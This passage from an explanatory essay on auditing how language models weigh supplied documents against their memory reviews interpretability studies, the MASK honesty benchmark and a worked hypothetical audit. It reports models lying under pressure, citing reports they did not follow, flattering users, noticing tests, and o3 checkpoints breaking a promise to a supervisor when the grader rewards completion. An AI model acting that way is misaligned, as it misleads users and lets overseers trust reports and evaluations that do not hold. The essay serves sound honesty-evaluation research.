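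Li, Chen and Tong (2025) raise the main objection to such labels in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. Their ParaConflict dataset presents a false fact either in one sentence or in a coherent paragraph. In Gemma-2b, they found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer in the one-sentence version. With the paragraph, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead. Removing one of these heads raised it by 13 percentage points with the single sentence and lowered it by 17 with the paragraph.

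Removing more heads at once could also weaken the effect. With the paragraph in place, Gemma-2b gave the remembered answer a probability of 3%. Removing the three most helpful heads raised this to 24%, but removing ten raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues argue that a head's contribution depends on what earlier layers have already added to the residual stream. Their method, JuICE, uses only heads whose effect has the same sign in every type of conflict. It runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run.

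Work on newer models suggests that the layers where a conflict appears are more consistent across models than the heads involved. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to their 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3, and found that the remembered and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between things a model had learned in training. These conflicts appeared in the last few layers of all four models tested, but the heads involved varied between models.

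An auditor who labels heads using one-line statements about capitals therefore can't assume the labels hold for a 150-page annual report. The weights behind sycophancy also overlap with those behind useful updating, which is a similar reason not to assign each component a single role.

### What image models encode but do not report

Researchers have studied the difference between failing to perceive evidence and discounting it most closely in models that accept images. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that the information in the image was present in the models' internal activity whether they answered from the image or from their prior. Replacing the activity at every token position moved 60–84% of outputs from the image's answer to the prior's, while replacing it only at the text tokens moved 0–2%. The intervention never moved an answer towards the image, even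 though the visual information was present.

A model may also contain information that a researcher can read but that plays no part in its answer. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found answers in the middle layers of three image models that the models did not state, but transplanting those layers' activity did not make the models give those answers. The only effective component was a head in InternVL3 that did not hold the answer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) found that spatial information reached the answer under some prompts but not others, and that asking for written reasoning could block it.

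Images can also override a model's prior knowledge. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a 78% probability of coming next after the words "The wolf is howling at the". Adding a picture that suggested "sun" cut this to 17%. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) built steering vectors that push a model towards either the image or its prior knowledge.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that determine whether a model answers from an image or from memory. They showed five models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. Switching off a small set of attention heads, drawn from the 2.5–4.8% that stood out in their tests, changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture. It changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers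 about the picture. They conclude that these models follow the image by default and need particular heads to answer from memory.

Some of those heads may just respond to the word "usually". When Lietzow and colleagues searched for heads by changing the picture instead of the question, switching off the ones they found changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. Vankadaru and DuTell had models complete a statement about an image and found heads that carry the image's evidence. In most of the designs they tested, removing 20 such heads reversed 4–25% of the answers that had followed the image. Tripling the heads' contribution recovered only 12–33% of the answers that had followed the prior. The two studies asked their models different questions, so the "default" may depend on the question as much as on the model.

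Vankadaru and DuTell also tried to predict the answer from activity partway through the network. Their predictions scored 0.80–0.83 for three LLaVA models but only 0.57 for Qwen2.5-VL, even three-quarters of the way through. Guessing would score 0.5. Evidence from the image reaches the answer position later in Qwen2.5-VL, so an auditor has to choose the layer separately for each model.

### When to look inside

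A detector predicts the source of an answer from patterns in the model's activity, and it can be accurate even if those patterns have no effect on the answer. An intervention changes the activity and checks whether the answer changes. Copying a component's activity from another run tests whether that component is enough to switch the answer, and turning the component off tests whether the answer depends on it. To establish what caused one answer, the auditor has to intervene on the run that produced it, because an average effect measured over other questions may not apply.

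Editing the document is also an intervention, and usually a much cheaper one.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited document | Text output | One extra run | Whether the answer follows the document |
| ContextCite | Token probabilities | About 32 extra runs | Which sentences the answer depends on |
| Learned attention weights | Attention weights | Under half a run, after training | Which deletions would probably matter |
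| ReDeEP | Attention weights and residual streams | One pass, after fitting | Whether an unsupported statement is likely |
| Context–memory direction | Ability to change activity | One extra run, after training | Whether the switch changes this answer |

The edited report is enough to show whether the answer about the manufacturer's revenue follows the document. Barua and colleagues did not need access to internal activity even to estimate their weights.

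Internal measurements are worth the effort if the model still answers $4.2 billion after the edit and the auditor wants to know why. If the logit lens shows $4.7 billion gaining probability in the later layers before $4.2 billion overtakes it, the model probably processed the new figure. If $4.7 billion never appears, the result is inconclusive, because the lens may have failed to detect it. Internal measurements also help when a clean edit is impractical, as with a medical scan, or when a company wants to screen millions of live answers without running the model twice for each one.

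A detector used for screening still needs labels from edited documents. These documents should vary in wording and in the kind of conflict they contain, since attention heads can change roles between a sentence and a paragraph. The auditor can then run the edit test on the answers the detector flags, and on a random sample of the rest to estimate how many it misses.

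## From measurements to a judgement about honesty

A follow rate of 30% or an integration weight of 0.4 describes what a model does. To call either one a fault, the auditor needs a standard for what the model should have done. A model that falls short of that standard weighs evidence badly, but that alone doesn't make it dishonest.

### Choosing the standard

The right answer depends first on the request. A user who asks for the figure in the edited report should get $4.7 billion, however strong the model's prior for $4.2 billion. If the user asks what the company earned, a legible report that provides 5 bits of evidence should outweigh a prior of 2 bits but not one of 8 bits, although the answer should ideally mention that the report gives a different figure. Before testing, the auditor should decide whether each prompt is about the report's figure or the company's actual earnings, and should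 accept an answer that gives both figures if the prompt is ambiguous.

The auditor must also decide how reliable the report appeared. Every edited report in an audit is wrong, but the model has no evidence of that. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, so the standard is how often annual reports are right outside the audit. Each item needs a new conversation, because after several doctored reports in a row a model could reasonably give later ones less weight.

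The relevant prior is the model's own. If training left a model confident in a wrong figure, and the model keeps that figure when a weak document contradicts it, its belief is false but it weighed the document correctly.

A model can also be consistent but wrong about how reliable its sources are. Suppose it estimates that users are right 99% of the time on questions with two options, when they are right 60% of the time. By its own estimate, a user's claim provides 6.6 bits of evidence, but the true figure is 0.6. A model that updates by 6.6 bits passes the test that Atwell and colleagues use, which compares a model's conclusions with its own stated probabilities, but fails a comparison with the users' actual track record. It is mistaken about users, which is different from deceiving them. Atwell and colleagues treat stated probabilities as behavioural commitments and assume nothing about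 the model's internal states.

Finally, someone has to decide how much dishonesty is acceptable. xAI's risk framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark before deployment. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises this threshold as far too lenient and notes that the company soon released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. Both sides used the same measurement but disagreed about whether a model with that rate should be released.

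### A changed belief or a changed report

*The MASK Benchmark* tests whether models state things they don't believe. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a checkable claim with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks about a security breach that the agent would rather hide.

For most examples, the researchers also ask about the claim in neutral conversations. They ask three times in the same words and, for yes-or-no claims, twice more through related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and the tested model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. On 150 examples, this procedure matched the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time.

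In March 2025, Grok 2 lied on 63% of examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Models trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. Some later models lie much less. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 unpublished examples, the highest honesty scores (100% minus the lying rate) are about 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But in *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, only two of the seven newer models tested were far more honest than the old trend predicted, and most of the others still fitted it.

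A model can get a high honesty score without being openly honest, because the score counts every example on which it doesn't lie, even if it has no belief to contradict. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of examples and so scored 86.9%, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. But it was openly honest on only 13.9% of examples, compared with Claude's 47.6%. On the other 73%, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

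The score also depends on what counts as an assertion. Some examples ask a model to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, such as the claim that George Washington Carver invented peanut butter. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an AI judge on these and found 13 replies that the judge flagged as lies but the reference labels did not. For 11 of them, the reference judge had decided that continuing the draft did not commit the model to the claim.

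Role-play raises the same difficulty. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that lying on a modified MASK fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20, possibly because the newer model follows instructions better. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a different version of the test that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, and reports rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Both the models and the scoring rule changed between the two cards, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the lower rates.

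For an audit of evidence, MASK has a more basic limit. Three quantities matter:

- the model's belief in a neutral conversation, B₀
- its belief after reading the pressure prompt, B₁
- its statement, S

A lie is a statement that differs from B₁, but MASK compares S with B₀. The comparison is valid only if the pressure prompt leaves the belief unchanged. Suppose a model believes $4.2 billion until the finance director tells it to write $4.7 billion in a press release. If it takes the instruction as evidence and now believes $4.7 billion, MASK would record a lie even though the model had only changed its mind. To avoid this, MASK excludes prompts that offer new evidence. Its results are therefore little guide to cases where a prompt both applies pressure and provides evidence, as happens whenever a knowledgeable user insists on a figure.

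About a quarter of the examples have no B₀. In these, the prompt supplies the facts, and MASK assumes that the model believes them.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show that a prompt can apparently change a model's belief. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. After MASK prompts, telling it "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always restored its real identity. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen also didn't have the lasting effect, which is evidence against simple obedience as the reason the claim persisted.

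An auditor can estimate B₁ with a similar follow-up that removes the pressure but leaves the evidence in place. MASK did this with GPT-4o, asking it outside its role whether its previous statement was true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. A model that had changed its mind should stand by its statement, but so would a model keeping up a lie, which is why Smith and colleagues warn against relying on interrogation alone. The auditor can add a question whose answer depends on the estimate but which doesn't mention the claim, such as which of two companies had the higher revenue.

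### Answers aimed at the grader

A model's answer may also depend on what it expects a grader to reward. A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs, for example during training. Its scoring criteria don't make any revenue figure more likely to be true, so they are neither a prior nor evidence about revenue. Similarly, the rewards in the lookout example changed when the lookout should report a signal but not what she sensed.

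In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task.

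| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 1.1 bits |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 6.1 bits |

Each copy learned two opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too. The researchers changed the copies' beliefs through training because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the stated preference as a test and sided with the user.

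The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance of influence among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less. This suggests the model learned to follow graders in particular rather than authorities in general. However, the evidence comes from one training run, and the extra training on documents may have altered the models in other ways.

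An auditor who ignores the grader will attribute its influence to something else. Suppose the prior favours $4.2 billion by 2 bits, the report favours $4.7 billion by 5, and the model expects a grader to check answers against the published $4.2 billion, which adds another 2 bits for $4.2 billion. The total for $4.2 billion is 2 − 5 + 2 = −1 bit. An auditor who includes only the prior and the report would solve 2 − 5w = −1 and conclude that the model gave the report a weight of 0.6, although it gave the report full weight.

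### A complete audit on invented data

All the figures in this example are invented. The auditor asks one question about each of 200 companies, with four candidate revenue figures, and wants the model's best estimate. For each company, the auditor picks a rival to the figure the model remembers and runs five tests, each in a new conversation:

1. Ask the question without any document.
2. Attach a report edited to show the rival figure, ask the question, then ask where the answer came from.
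3. Attach the same report and ask only what figure it prints.
4. Have the user claim the rival figure, and state that this user has been right on 90% of similar questions.
5. Have a financial database give the same figure, with the same stated record.

The auditor assumes the report provides 5 bits of evidence for the edited figure, so a calibrated model should adopt that figure wherever its prior favours the remembered one by less than 5 bits. The table shows the answers from the second test.

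| Prior for remembered figure | Questions | Edited figure | Remembered figure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 bits | 150 | 58 | 82 | 10 |
| Above 5 bits | 50 | 2 | 46 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 128 | 12 |

The follow rate is 60/200, or 30%. Its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.032

or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. A calibrated model would have followed the report on 150 questions, or 75%. The 46 remembered answers in the second row are correct by this standard, and the 82 in the first row are not.

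The model gives the printed figure on 194 of 200 questions in the third test, so poor reading can't explain the gap. On average, the report moves the log-odds by 2 bits towards the edited figure. If the prior has a weight of one, the report's weight is 2/5.

For the claims, a record of 90% on questions with four options is worth 4.8 bits. The database moves the model 4.9 bits towards the rival figure and the user moves it 6.1. The user-specific shift is therefore

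6.1 − 4.9 = 1.2 bits

If the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 3.5 bits, its standard error is 3.5/√200, or about 0.25 bits, and the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7 bits. The model gives about the right weight to the database and too much weight to the user.

The source question produces these answers, leaving out the 12 questions on which the model gave neither figure:

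| Figure given | Credits the report | Credits its own knowledge | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited (60) | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Remembered (128) | 80 | 48 | 62.5% |

The overall source-report error rate is 44% (83/188), but the separate rates are more useful. When the model answers from memory, the report it cites gives a different figure almost two-thirds of the time.

Each finding supports a different judgement. The low weight on reports is a fault in weighing evidence if the reports looked genuine. The user-specific shift could be either excess trust or flattery, so the auditor repeats the fourth test and tells the model that only an independent grader will see its answer. If the user's claim still moves the model by 6.0 bits, excess trust is the likelier explanation. The 80 false citations raise the most serious honesty concern because they misinform the user about the basis for the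 model's answer, though they don't prove that it lied.

### From patterns to diagnoses

Most patterns fit more than one diagnosis, so the auditor often needs a further test.

| Pattern | Diagnoses that fit | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the remembered figure despite a weak prior | Misread the report, or discounted it | Ask what the report prints |
| Reads the edited figure correctly but doesn't adopt it | Undervalues documents, or noticed the edit | Make every related figure consistent and repeat |
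| Moves further for the user than for an equally reliable source | Trusts users too much, or tells them what they want to hear | Change who will see the answer, then ask a question that depends on the estimate |
| Rejects claims from users and reliable sources alike | Has a strong prior, or is stubborn | Match the priors and offer true claims where the model is wrong |
| Moves too far for every source | Overvalues claims, or discounts its prior | Vary the rival figure so that its prior probability changes |
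| Says one thing under pressure and another in a neutral conversation | Lied, changed its mind, or played a role | Remove the pressure but keep the evidence; separately, make clear that the answer is not fiction |
| Changes its answer when the grading rule changes | Seeks reward, or takes the rule as a clue to what the user wants | Set the grader's preference against the user's |
| Gives a different figure on each run without a report | Invents figures, or finds the question ambiguous | Specify the year, currency and definition of revenue |

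In the hypothetical audit, the third test has ruled out the misreading in the first row. The second row remains unresolved until the auditor checks the edits.

### Checks on the result

Priors close to the dividing line can make a correct answer look like an error. Suppose the prior varies across paraphrases of a question with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, and 30 of the 150 questions in the first row have priors between 4.2 and 5 bits. The model followed the report on only three of these. Without them, it followed the report on 55 of 120 questions, or 46%, still far below the standard. If removing the borderline questions had closed most of the gap, the auditor could not have blamed the model.

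The standard error also assumes the questions are independent. If the auditor had asked four questions about each of 50 companies, and answers about the same company had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise from 3.2 to about 4.5 points.

An auditor who looks at enough subgroups will find a striking one by chance. Suppose the 200 companies fall into eight sectors of 25, and the model follows the report for only three of the 25 retailers, or 12%, compared with 33% elsewhere. In a single comparison, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But with eight independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability of at least one result below 5% is about a third. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by eight, which gives 0.6%, and the retail gap does not meet this threshold. The user-specific shift, at nearly five standard errors, easily meets it.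 The auditor should choose the main comparisons in advance and test any surprising result on new questions.

Unrealistic documents are harder to correct for, because more questions of the same kind won't help. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see various MASK prompts in real use. Three found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. An auditor can ask the model both questions, in separate conversations, about the edited reports and about untouched ones, then compare the replies, since being asked these questions can itself make a model suspicious.

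A model may also notice the edit while answering. Suppose that on 24 of the 200 questions, the model points out that the revenue figure conflicts with another number in the report, and answers with the remembered figure each time. Excluding these questions raises the follow rate only from 30% to 34%, but the model may have noticed other edits without mentioning them. xAI found that Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested in 9% of its alignment audits, and cautioned that this doesn't rule out awareness the model never expressed.

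The auditor can therefore rebuild a sample of the reports so that the divisional totals, growth rates and earnings all fit the new figure. If the report now moves the model by close to 5 bits, the weight of 0.4 was a justified response to visible tampering. If the report still moves it by only 2 bits, visible inconsistencies no longer justify that weight. The model may still treat the figure itself as a sign of tampering, so the auditor should also use unedited reports that contradict something the model remembers incorrectly.
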